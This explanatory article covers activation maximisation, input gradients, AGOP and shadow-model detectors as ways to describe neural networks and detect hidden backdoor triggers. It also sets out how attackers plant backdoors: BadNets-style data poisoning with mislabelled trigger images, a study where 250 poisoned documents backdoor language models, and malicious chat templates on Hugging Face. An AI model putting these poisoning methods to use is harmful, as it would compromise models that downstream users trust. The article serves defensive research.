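# Activation maximisation and input gradients as signatures of trained neural networks

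## Networks, gradients and hidden triggers

Activation maximisation describes a trained neural network by searching for the input that makes some part of the network as active as possible. The closely related input gradient measures how much that activity changes when each part of the input changes slightly. Researchers first used both to see what image classifiers had learned, and later to detect hidden triggers. A hidden trigger is a pattern that somebody planted so that the network misbehaves whenever the pattern appears in its input. Ordinary testing does not find it. A defender can compute a set of numbers, called a signature, from the optimised inputs and gradients, and check whether it looks more like the signature of a clean network or of a compromised one.

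### A classifier as a function

A trained image classifier is a function that takes an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel (three if the image is in colour), and returns a list with one number for each class. It computes these numbers in layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's numbers by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write this as aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where aᵢ is the activations of layer i, wᵢ its weights, bᵢ its constants and φ the non-linear function.

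The raw scores from the last layer are called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all of them. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the second and third logits drop to −3 while the first stays at 2, the probability of the first class rises to 0.99. This is why Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used logits to visualise a single class. They also tried probabilities, but the pictures were less distinct.

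A unit is any single measurable value inside the network or at its output. The small digit classifier that Gu and colleagues used has many units. It passes a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels through a layer of 16 channels, another of 32, and then 512 neurons, and ends in ten logits, one per digit. A channel is a grid of neurons that all apply the same small filter at different places in the image, so researchers often treat the grid as one unit, for example by averaging its values.

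Language models also fit this description. Their input is a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and their logits score every token that could come next. However, a token cannot be changed slightly, as a pixel's brightness can. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on hidden triggers, notes that image networks are differentiable all the way back to the input. That made it much easier to search for triggers in them.

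### Two gradients

Training sets the network's weights. The developer supplies examples with their correct labels, and a loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from those labels. An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards through the layers and computes, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Together, these values form the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. The training program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many thousands of times.

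The same algorithm computes the input gradient, but with the weights held fixed and the input allowed to vary. For example, a classifier might score a two-pixel image as 3x₁ − 2x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the pixel values. If the pixels are 5 and 1, the gradient of the score with respect to the weights is (5, 1), which is the image, and the gradient with respect to the input is (3, −2), which is the weights. The input gradient therefore describes the classifier, showing that brightening the first pixel raises the score and brightening the second lowers it.

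In this toy case the input gradient is the same for every image, but in a deep network it varies from image to image because the layers are non-linear. Simonyan and colleagues therefore approximate the score of a class near a particular image I₀ as w·I + b, where w is the derivative of the score at I₀. A small change moves the score most at the pixels with the largest values in w. A single backward pass gives the values for all the pixels, so the method takes little computation. Activation maximisation repeats this pass many times, changing the image a little at each step in the direction that raises the chosen unit's activation.

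### How a trigger gets into a network

A trojaned model (often called "backdoored") works normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains the trigger, it outputs the target class chosen by the attacker. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, names BadNets as the first attack to create such a model by poisoning the training data.

In BadNets, the attacker needs to change only the training data. The attacker copies some of the training images, adds the trigger to the copies, labels them as the target class, and trains the network as usual on the originals and the copies. The trigger is the only feature that reliably predicts the label on the altered copies, so training favours weights that respond to it. The network also learns the correct labels for all the other images.

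Gu and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, using a bright pixel or a small bright pattern in the corner as the trigger. They trained a separate network for each of the 90 ways to mislabel one digit as another. With the single-pixel trigger, the error on normal images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained on clean data, and sometimes slightly lower. When the trigger was present, the networks gave the attacker's label at least 99.9% of the time.

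They then tested US traffic signs, using a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as one of the triggers. The trojaned network averaged 89.3% accuracy on normal images, compared with 90.0% for the clean network. When stop signs had the square on them, it classified 90.3% of them as speed-limit signs. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

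A buyer who checked either network on held-out test images would have accepted it, because none of those images carries the trigger. Testing for the trigger directly would require knowing what it is. Retraining the network for a new task does not reliably remove the trigger's effect. When Gu and colleagues retrained the later layers of a trojaned US network on clean Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on normal images and 61.6% on images with the trigger. In a network without the trojan that was retrained the same way, the trigger lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points.

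The trigger did leave a trace inside the network, though. In the traffic-sign networks, three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer were active only when the trigger was in the image. Signature methods depend on such traces, but other attacks may not leave one as clear. Later attacks keep the labels correct or edit the weights directly, instead of using mislabelled images.

Defining a trojan is also harder than it sounds. Reese and colleagues describe false positives as a major problem throughout their programme. A badly trained classifier that keeps confusing two classes can look trojaned. So can a clean classifier given an adversarial example, an input that someone has optimised after training to cause a mistake. In both cases, a pattern that nobody planted reliably produces the wrong output.

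### Why this matters to someone who downloads a model

Most people who use a large model did not train it, and hardly anyone can inspect all its training data. An attacker needs to poison only a small amount of that data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed poisoned documents into the training text. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally without it, but 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. These results suggest that the number of documents needed stays roughly constant as models grow, at least for a behaviour as simple as printing gibberish. Researchers had previously assumed that an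 attacker needs a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models safer than small ones.

Altering a finished model takes even less. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, the security lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear used ten poisoned examples to make an open-weight model write code with a serious security hole. It took about an hour and cost under $100.

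Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers were not being seen in real-world use, and that the programme's detectors had found no coordinated attack in models from public repositories. This is only limited reassurance, because in the same report they consider traditional detection methods obsolete for today's large language models.

Most of the malicious models that people have found work by means other than triggers in the weights. Microsoft, which has built a scanner for backdoored language models, distinguishes tampering with a model's code, which ordinary malware scanning can address, from hidden behaviour in the weights, which such scanning does not detect. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. The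 scan found five malicious repositories with 2,428 downloads in total. The malicious content was in the template that formats a user's message before it reaches the model, and in some cases also in a program appended to the file. In one of the two campaigns, a trigger phrase switched on hidden instructions, so a user would have seen much the same behaviour as with a trojaned model. The weights played no part in any of the five, so a signature computed from them would have missed them all. The scan looked at templates and stray bytes, so it provides no evidence about triggers in weights.

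### Access, shadow models and AUC

What a defender can compute depends on access. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, give the definitions that most work on detection follows. A defender with white-box access knows the network's structure and all its weights. One with black-box access can only submit inputs and get back the probability of each class. (NIST defines the terms for attackers, and its white-box attacker also knows the training data. A person who downloads a model usually doesn't, but still counts as a white-box defender in Xu and colleagues' sense.)

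Backpropagation requires the model's weights, so only a white-box defender can use it to compute exact input gradients. A black-box defender can estimate them by changing one pixel at a time and observing the output. For a 28 by 28 image, this takes 785 queries, one for the original and one for each pixel, whereas a white-box defender needs a single backward pass. Many commercial language models return only text, without probabilities, which makes even the estimate difficult.

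To use a signature, a defender needs to know what a suspicious one looks like. Defenders usually learn this by training shadow models, which are networks for the same task, some clean and some deliberately trojaned. The defender computes a signature for each and trains a detector to tell the two groups apart. Shadow models can be much worse at the task than the suspect model. Xu and colleagues trained theirs on a clean dataset 2% of the size of the suspect model's training set. NIST considers the need to train thousands of shadow models the main limitation of this approach. Another weakness is that the detector learns only from the kinds of trojan the defender thought to plant.

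Researchers usually report how well a detector works as an AUC, short for "area under the curve". This is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose two trojaned models score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The trojaned model scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.0.

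The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. In the example, a defender who flags everything above 0.5 catches one trojaned model, misses the other and raises one false alarm, and the AUC does not show where to set that threshold. It also does not depend on how common trojaned models are. In the programme that Reese and colleagues describe, about half of the 19,264 test models were trojaned. In a repository where only one model in a thousand is trojaned, a detector with a very good AUC could catch 90% of the trojaned models and wrongly flag 5% of the clean ones. Out of 10,000 models, it would flag nine trojaned ones and about 500 clean ones.

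### Three questions for a signature

People compute signatures to answer three different questions, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

One use of these signatures is to show what a network has learned, often through an image that a person inspects. If the image that most activates the "cow" logit is full of grass, the classifier has probably learned to rely on the background as well as the animal. This is useful to know whether or not anyone has tampered with the network.

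Signatures can also be used to detect whether a network hides a trigger. *TRIGS* (Hussein, Janakiraman and AbdAlmageed, 2024) optimises a set of images for each classifier and trains a detector on the result. For this purpose, the signatures of clean models should be as similar as possible, because the detector has to treat clean classifiers alike even when they started training from different random weights.

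The remaining question is which model this is, or which model it came from. A company might ask this if a rival's product behaves suspiciously like its own. A signature used to answer it is a fingerprint. (Hussein and colleagues use "fingerprint" for the trace that a trigger leaves in a signature, which has nothing to do with identity.) The two clean classifiers need different fingerprints, but a copy of either should keep its fingerprint even after further training. Identification therefore depends on the differences between clean models that a trigger detector has to ignore.

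## Finding the input that most excites a unit

Each of these uses requires turning a table of weights into something a person can look at or a detector can measure. Activation maximisation does this by producing an optimised image.

A simpler method than activation maximisation is to run a dataset through the network and keep the images that excite the unit most. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) considered this in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* before they introduced activation maximisation. They did not know how many images to keep or how to combine them, and perhaps only part of each image mattered to the unit. Someone looking for a hidden trigger has a worse problem, because the dataset almost certainly contains no image with the trigger.

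### The search, step by step

Let h(x) be the activation of a unit when the network receives the image x. Erhan and colleagues look for

x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

which means the image with the highest activation among all images whose norm is ρ. The norm ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, and they set ρ to the average norm of the images in the dataset. Some limit of this kind is necessary, because otherwise the program could often raise the activation just by making the same pattern stronger. Simonyan and colleagues used a penalty instead of a fixed norm. They maximised S(x) − λ‖x‖², where S is the logit of a class and λ sets how heavily large pixel values count against the image.

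The search has four steps:

1. Choose a starting image.
2. Run it through the network, then work backwards from the unit to get the input gradient, ∂h/∂x.
3. Move the image a little way along the gradient: x ← x + η ∂h/∂x, where η is the step size. If there is a penalty, subtract its gradient as well.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the stopping rule applies.

Erhan and colleagues started from random pixel values between 0 and 1, rescaled the image to norm ρ after every step, and stopped when the activation was no longer rising by much. Simonyan and colleagues started from an image of zeros and added the average training image to the result. Later researchers mostly fix the number of steps in advance. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) used 1,000 steps for every unit in four different networks, and *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev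 and Schubert, 2017) used 2,560. Olah and colleagues also noticed that the search was still improving when they gave it exponentially more steps, so published pictures often show where the search stopped rather than a true maximum.

Activation minimisation follows the same steps but moves the image against the unit's gradient, with the penalty still holding the pixel values down.

The search can also target a combination of units. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) maximises the summed activations of several neurons that contribute to one prediction. *Probing the Probes* (2025) maximises the alignment between a layer's activity and a direction that represents a concept, such as "boat". For a neuron inside the network, Erhan and colleagues measured the activation before the non-linear function. This matters when that function replaces negative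 numbers with zero, because an inactive neuron measured after it would have a gradient of zero and the search could not begin.

The method took about eight years to reach its familiar form. Erhan and colleagues used networks with three hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits and on photographic patches of 12 by 12 pixels. They fed each image they made back into the network and found that it mostly excited the unit it was made for. Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to a classifier with 1,000 classes of photograph and got images showing several views of an object at once. Olah and colleagues then visualised every channel of GoogLeNet, a much deeper classifier, and spent most of their effort on removing noise.

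### A four-pixel example

The whole calculation can be done by hand for a linear unit, h(x) = w·x, that receives four pixels in a row. If the penalty is half the squared norm, the program maximises

w·x − ½‖x‖²

The gradient of this expression is w − x. It is zero only when x = w, so the best input is w. If the program starts from zeros with a step size of 0.5, each step halves the remaining distance. The image becomes ½w, then ¾w, then ⅞w, and after ten steps it is within 0.1% of w. Any other starting image also converges to w.

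A clean unit might have w = (1, 1, 1, 0) and a trojaned one w = (1, 1, 1, 5), where the fourth pixel holds the trigger. Both units give the same score to any image whose fourth pixel is zero, such as (1, 1, 1, 0), which scores 3. Testing them on images without the trigger therefore can't distinguish them. If the fourth pixel of that image is changed to 1, the clean unit still gives 3 but the trojaned unit gives 8.

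Activation maximisation distinguishes the clean unit from the trojaned one without any image that contains the trigger. It returns (1, 1, 1, 0) for the clean unit, with a squared norm of 3, and (1, 1, 1, 5) for the trojaned unit, with a squared norm of 28. The trigger pixel contributes 25 of that 28, or about 89%.

For minimisation, the program looks for the lowest value of w·x + ½‖x‖². The gradient is w + x, which is zero at x = −w, so for the trojaned unit the program returns (−1, −1, −1, −5). Negative values make sense if zero stands for average brightness. With a linear unit, this adds nothing to what maximisation shows, because the result is the maximising input with its sign reversed. A deep network lacks this symmetry, so the image that most suppresses a unit can have quite different content from the one that most excites it.

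The example is an easy case for two reasons. A linear unit's weights can be read directly, without a search, and the trigger's weight is large. If that weight were 0.5 instead of 5, the trigger would account for only 8% of the squared norm, which could be mistaken for an ordinary difference between two clean networks. A working trigger has to outweigh everything else in the image, so there is some reason to expect a strong response to it, but a search in a deep network may still miss it.

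### Why a deep network returns noise

When Olah and colleagues ran the search on a deep network without further restrictions, they got images full of meaningless high-frequency texture, in which the brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next. The units responded strongly to these images.

Part of the explanation is the number of pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose the gradient of a logit has magnitude 0.01 at each of them. Changing every number by 0.01 in the favourable direction then raises the logit by about 15, although a person would hardly see the difference. Gradient ascent lines up small changes with the gradient at every step, whereas those in an ordinary photograph do not all line up with it. People construct adversarial examples in much the same way, and Olah and colleagues think the two phenomena are closely related.

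Olah and colleagues trace some of the texture's fineness to layers that skip positions or combine small blocks of neurons into one value. On the backward pass, these layers send more of the gradient to some pixels than to their neighbours, in a checkerboard pattern. They add that nobody fully understands the effect. It also seems to be worse in newer networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, optimised images for all 1,000 logits of a vision transformer, a more recent type of image network. The images had far more high-frequency content than photographs, and the researchers did not see this in older networks such as VGG.

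### What each remedy does to the picture

Researchers deal with the noise by restricting the search, and each restriction also leaves its mark on the picture.

The simplest is the penalty on the squared norm, usually called an L2 penalty. It keeps pixel values small but has no preference for smooth images. The rows (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 0, 1) both have a squared norm of 2, although the second is a miniature checkerboard. Total variation does distinguish them, because it adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, uses the standard formula

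TV(x) = Σ √((x[i+1, j] − x[i, j])² + (x[i, j+1] − x[i, j])²)

where i and j are the row and column of a pixel and the sum runs over all pixels and colours. For a single row, this is just the sum of the absolute differences, which is 1 for the first row above and 3 for the second.

Total variation also penalises sharp detail that the unit responds to, such as edges or the trigger in the four-pixel example. If the program subtracts 2·TV(x) from the trojaned unit's objective, the best input becomes roughly (1.67, 1.67, 1.67, 3), and the trigger's share of the squared norm falls from 89% to 52%. With 3·TV(x), the best input is (2, 2, 2, 2), which no longer contains the trigger, because a lone bright pixel is the high-frequency detail that the penalty is meant to suppress. Blurring the image at every step, another common remedy, has a similar effect.

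Randomly transforming the image at each step steers the search towards patterns that still excite the unit after small movements. Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels before computing each gradient. A checkerboard that excites the unit only when it lines up exactly with the network's grid stops working after a small shift, but a dog's face remains recognisable. The transformations would also suppress a trigger that works only in one exact position. In the four-pixel case, averaging the trojaned unit's score over all four positions, with pixels wrapping around from one end to the other, gives every pixel a weight of 2, and the best input is again flat. That case is extreme, because most image networks apply the same filters everywhere and so respond to many patterns wherever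 they appear.

Flovik combined both penalties with random transformations to visualise a feature active on images of golf balls. The picture went from random noise to vague circles and then to what was clearly a golf ball.

Frequency constraints rely on the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, from very broad to very fine. Each wave has a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its peaks fall). Olah and colleagues had the program adjust the waves instead of the pixels, after rescaling them so that fine waves no longer dominated each step of the search. The same images still excite the unit most, but the method changes which of them the search reaches. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the method only speeds up the search or also restricts it.

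Fel and colleagues found that this approach fails on modern networks, however many random transformations they added. Their method, MACO, represents each wave as re^{iφ}, with magnitude r and phase φ. It fixes every r at its average over a large set of photographs and optimises only the phases, because people recognise objects mainly by phase. MACO needs only two random transformations, cropping and added noise, and has no penalty to tune. But every picture it produces has the same mix of broad and fine waves as an average photograph. It cannot produce a single bright pixel on a plain background, for example, because that requires all waves to be equally strong.

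Generative priors give the most realistic pictures. The program adjusts the input to a generator, a second network trained to produce realistic images, and the generator produces the picture. Olah and colleagues warn that it may be unclear which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which from the generator. A generator trained only on clean photographs might also be unable to produce the trigger.

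All of these remedies were designed to make the images readable to people. A defender who feeds the optimised images to a detector may do better with weaker restrictions and more noise.

### Different starting points, different images

A linear unit has one best input, but a unit in a deep network can have many local maxima, which are images that no small change can improve. The search climbs to one near its starting point. Erhan and colleagues expected this to be a problem, but when they ran the search from nine random starts for each unit, they got roughly the same pattern almost every time. They suggested either that they had been lucky or that units in networks like theirs tend to have a single dominant pattern.

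In larger networks, a single unit may respond to several different things. Olah and colleagues found one unit that responded to several kinds of ball, and another that responded to the faces of cats and foxes but also to car bodies. A single run may show only one of these things, or a blend, so they optimised several images at once and rewarded differences between them. For one unit, the ordinary search produced what looked like the top of a dog's head. The varied set suggested that the unit was responding mainly to fur, and a check against real photographs, one of which showed a spoon with a furry-looking texture, broadly confirmed this. However, forcing the images apart can add unrelated details such as stray eyes.

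When different starts gave different images, Erhan and colleagues kept the one with the highest activation. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, found that this does not reliably select the most recognisable image. TRIBE v2 is a network that predicts how a person's brain will respond to a video, so neuroscience gives an independent basis for judging what the images should show. Bladon and Bent optimised images for seven visual regions, with five random starts for each. For the region that responds to faces, all five images contained facial features, but the one with the highest predicted activation was not clearly the most face-like. They recommend choosing by eye from several runs.

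The evidence for this is thin. It comes from one model and five images. The researchers judged the images themselves, and they had replaced one with the clearest face the method had ever produced. This is enough to show that the rule can fail, but not how often it does.

Their other measurements give a reason to expect such failures. The best greyscale image for the face region had a predicted activation of 0.339, about four times the 0.080 of a photograph of a real face. When they allowed colour, the activation was almost the same, at 0.343, but fine texture covered the face and contributed to the score. One cannot tell from an activation value how much of it comes from the recognisable part of the image. Still, *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) reports that images optimised for the predicted response of a brain region reliably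 activated that region in people's brain scans.

A defender comparing models can remove the randomness by starting every search from the same image, such as the image of zeros that Simonyan and colleagues used. But the defender then finds only one maximum per unit, and a trigger might lie near a different one.

### Methods of 2025 and 2026

Much current work still uses the older tools. *Probing the Probes* uses the random transformations from 2017, and *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations* generates its images with MACO. But several newer methods change something more basic than the penalty.

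*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until its activations have a similar distribution to those of real images, instead of maximising the activation. The method first records how active each channel is across a set of reference images, such as photographs of the class in question. It then sorts the activations from the reference images and from the new image, and adjusts the new image to reduce the squared difference between values of the same rank. An image that repeats one motif everywhere has too many high values in some channels, so the optimisation moves away from it. For units inside the network, VITAL also weights each activation by how much it contributes to the unit, which keeps out things like the grass behind an animal.

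VITAL's pictures are much easier to recognise than MACO's. ResNet50, a widely used classifier, assigned 99.9% of VITAL's pictures to the intended class, compared with 29.4% of MACO's. MACO raises the logit of the intended class but doesn't stop other logits from rising further. CLIP, a separate network that matches images with text, identified the right class for 66.6% of VITAL's pictures, 12.9% of MACO's and 69.1% of real photographs. VITAL takes about 40 seconds per picture, compared with 23 to 28 for MACO.

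Some of this success must come from the reference images. When VITAL draws a class, its basic objective uses only the activations of earlier layers on photographs of that class, not the logit. This makes it good for showing what the network responds to in ordinary images. It is less promising for finding a trigger, because clean reference images would steer the search away from any activity that only the trigger causes.

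Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, change the direction of each step instead. For any one image, a deep network acts like a linear unit whose weights depend on that image. The ordinary gradient also includes the effect of those weights changing with the image. Satkiewicz and colleagues keep only the weights and call the resulting direction a pullback. They also make the on-off gating of neurons gradual during the backward pass, so that a neuron just below its threshold still passes on part of the signal.

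Ten such steps, starting from an ordinary photograph and with no penalty, produced recognisable features of the target class, such as ostrich-like necks, beaks and eyes in photographs that contained no ostrich. Ten ordinary gradient steps produced mostly noise. However, the softening is still a choice that shapes the picture, and the steps no longer follow the direction that raises the logit fastest.

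Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, give up the idea of a single best image. They look for a whole distribution of images, q, whose average activation is at least some chosen level, and which otherwise stays as close as possible to the distribution of natural images, p. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q. The solution is

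q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β s(x))

where s(x) is the activation and β is larger when the chosen level is higher. In other words, an image is likely under q if it is plausible as a natural image and also excites the unit.

In this formula, a hand-made penalty R acts as a crude guess at what natural images look like, because maximising s(x) − λR(x) is the same as finding the most probable image with exp(−λR(x)) in place of p(x). In the four-pixel example, using half the squared norm as the penalty amounts to assuming that every pixel is independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. With β = 1, q is then the distribution of such noise centred on w.

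Activation maximisation returns w, the centre of the cloud, but hardly any image drawn from q lies there. A typical four-pixel image is about 2 away from w, and for a colour image with 150,528 values the distance would be about 388. Zhou and colleagues make the same point about deep networks, where the image that most excites a unit can be quite unlike the images that normally excite it.

To draw images from q, they use a diffusion model, a generator that starts from noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step, they also push the image toward higher activation. They tested this on 100 features of DINOv3, a large image network, and adjusted each method so that the activations were similar. Four people then rated, from 1 to 4, how clearly each set of pictures showed a common idea. The new method averaged 2.92 and MACO 1.92, but the new method is slower and needs more memory.

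Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours natural-looking pictures and may miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network, as many triggers are. An artificial pattern that almost never occurs in photographs has a p(x) close to zero, which only a very strong activation could offset. The diffusion model is also a learned prior, so it is still hard to say how much of each picture comes from the network under study.

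## Input gradients as a summary of what a network responds to

Activation maximisation computes an input gradient at every step, moves the image along it and then discards the gradient. A defender can instead compute one gradient for each of a few thousand images and pool them to describe the network, which requires no search or penalty.

### The gradient and the Jacobian

For a unit f and an input x made up of d numbers, the input gradient is the list

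∇f(x) = (∂f/∂x₁, ∂f/∂x₂, …, ∂f/∂x_d)

A classifier has one such list for each logit. Stacking the lists as rows gives the Jacobian, J(x), a table in which row i and column j hold the rate at which logit i changes with pixel j. Each row takes one backward pass. For 1,000 classes and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the Jacobian has about 150 million entries, so people usually work with the row for one class or with a summary of the table. (Researchers have also used Jacobians to fingerprint language models.)

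A gradient describes only what happens close to the input. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) defines it as the effect of changing each pixel within a small neighbourhood. This limit is easiest to see in a network built from ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero. The gradient of such a network is the set of weights that applies at the current image. When a ReLU switches on or off, a different set applies, and the old gradient contains no information about the new weights.

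A pixel can matter to the score even when its gradient is zero. Suppose the score rises with a pixel's brightness up to 0.5 and then stays flat. At a brightness of 0.8 the gradient is zero, but setting the brightness to 0 would lower the score.

### A dormant trigger

The reverse case matters more for hidden triggers. Consider a unit with four pixels between 0 and 1:

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 10·ReLU(x₄ − 0.5)

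The fourth pixel holds the trigger, and it has no effect until its brightness passes 0.5. On any image where x₄ = 0, the gradient is (1, 1, 1, 0), the same as for a clean unit that computes x₁ + x₂ + x₃. The gradient becomes (1, 1, 1, 10) only when x₄ is above 0.5.

Activation maximisation has the same blind spot, because it follows these gradients. With half the squared norm as the penalty, the first three pixels always climb to 1 and contribute 0.5 each to the penalised value. The fourth pixel ends up in a different place depending on where it starts:

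| Starting x₄ | Slope at the start | Final x₄ | Final penalised value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 9.4 | 1 | 6 |

If the program starts at 0.4, only the penalty affects it, and it moves back to 0. If it starts at 0.6, it climbs to 1, where the trigger adds 5 to the score and the penalty subtracts 0.5. This maximum is four times as high as the other, but a search that starts from an image of zeros never reaches it.

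Random starting points help here, since half of them have x₄ above 0.5. They help much less if the trigger depends on more pixels. If ten pixels all had to be above 0.5, only about one random start in 1,000 would activate it.

Another remedy is SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 around x₄ = 0.4, about 16% of the copies cross the threshold, and the average gradient for the fourth pixel is 1.6. But at x₄ = 0 the threshold is five standard deviations away, and almost no copies cross it.

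Real triggers can be dormant too, as the trigger-only neurons in the traffic-sign networks of Gu and colleagues showed.

### Pooling gradients over many inputs

The obvious way to pool gradients is to average them, but this can cancel out the effect that matters. If a pixel raises the score in half of the images and lowers it equally in the other half, its average gradient is zero. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, instead use the average gradient outer product, or AGOP:

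G = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

The outer product of a gradient with itself is a table of the products of every pair of entries, including each entry with itself. For the gradient (3, −2), the table has rows (9, −6) and (−6, 4). The gradient (−3, 2) gives the same table, so the two no longer cancel when summed. For a network with several outputs, JᵀJ replaces the outer product inside the sum, and it equals the sum of the tables for the separate logits.

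The diagonal of G holds the average squared gradient of each pixel and can be viewed as an image. The off-diagonal entries show which pixels act together. For a small change in a direction z of length 1, the average squared effect on the output is proportional to zᵀGz. The leading eigenvector of G maximises this value, so it is the change to which the network is most sensitive, averaged over the data (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025, *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*). The size of G depends only on the size of the input, so G can be used to compare networks with different structures. For large images, G is impractical to store, with nearly 23 billion entries at 150,528 values per image, but a defender can keep just the diagonal or a few leading eigenvectors.

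Radhakrishnan and colleagues used the diagonal to find out what networks relied on. They trained a network to tell trucks from planes in 1,000 images, each with a small star in the corner that was gold for trucks and black for planes. The diagonal showed that the network used only the star. Another network recognised lipstick in photographs of faces with 90.8% accuracy, but its diagonal highlighted the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test image with the same person's lips lowered accuracy by only 3.7 points, while doing the same with the eyes lowered it by 27.2 points.

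The star looks like a trigger, but it was in every image, so the gradients could register it. The dormant unit shows the effect of a rare pattern. On clean images, the fourth row and column of G contain only zeros. If 1% of the images contain the trigger, the trigger pixel's diagonal entry is 1, the same as each ordinary pixel's, and the pixel makes up less than 1% of the squared length of the leading direction. If 10% contain it, the entry rises to 10 and the share to about 95%. What we can learn about a network from G therefore depends heavily on the images used to compute it.

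A simpler way to pool gradients is to ignore their positions and count how many are large or small. In *TrojanInterpret*, Pilipenko, Nutfullin and colleagues optimised images to raise or lower a network's activations, added random triggers to them, and recorded the gradients that each suspect network produced. A detector trained on histograms of these gradients had an average AUC of 0.84 for triggers blended into the whole image, but only 0.57 for small patches, which is little better than guessing. The detector's 96% accuracy for blended triggers is hard to reconcile with an AUC of 0.84 unless the test included many more clean models than trojaned ones.

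### The link to the weights

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also made a stronger claim, that G matches the network's first-layer weights. If W₁ is the table of these weights, then W₁ᵀW₁ has one row and one column per pixel, just as G does, and its diagonal shows how strongly the first layer weights each pixel. The claim, called the Neural Feature Ansatz ("ansatz" means an educated guess), is that after training

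W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ G^α

for some positive power α, where a power of a matrix keeps its eigenvectors and raises its eigenvalues to that power. If this held everywhere, gradients would reveal the first layer's weights to someone who could not see them.

On four tasks using photographs of faces, the correlation between the two tables ranged from 0.970 to 0.998. Across 121 tabular datasets, the median correlation in each layer was above 0.85. For that experiment, the researchers set the first-layer weights close to zero at the start to reduce the influence of their random starting values. The version published in *Science* in 2024, *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks*, extended the evidence to convolutional and recurrent networks and to language models.

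*Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) later noted that the similarity is typically high but below 1, and that it varies with the starting weights, the architecture, the data and the training procedure. Tansley and colleagues proved that the right power of G depends on depth. In a network of L purely linear layers, the power is 1/L, because the gradient is a product of L weight tables, which makes G grow with depth in a way that W₁ᵀW₁ does not. The proof requires either matching starting weights in adjacent layers or weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training.

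With non-linear layers, there may be no power of G that matches W₁ᵀW₁. Tansley and colleagues give the example ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), which a network can compute exactly with first-layer weights of 1 and 0. Its W₁ᵀW₁ is diagonal because each neuron depends on only one input. But both ReLUs are active in a quarter of cases, so G has non-zero values off the diagonal, as does every power of G.

In *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) constructed a case, similar to the problem of a dormant trigger, in which gradients on typical data miss a rare feature that the weights contain. They trained a small network to compute 0.02·x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ on data in which all but about one input in 100,000 was (1, 1, 0, 0). The term x₃x₄ has zero gradient at that input, so the full gradient is (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0) and G reflects almost only x₁ and x₂. The weights mostly represented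 x₃ and x₄, because x₃x₄ has the much larger coefficient. The similarity between G and W₁ᵀW₁ was below 0.068, where 1 would be a perfect match.

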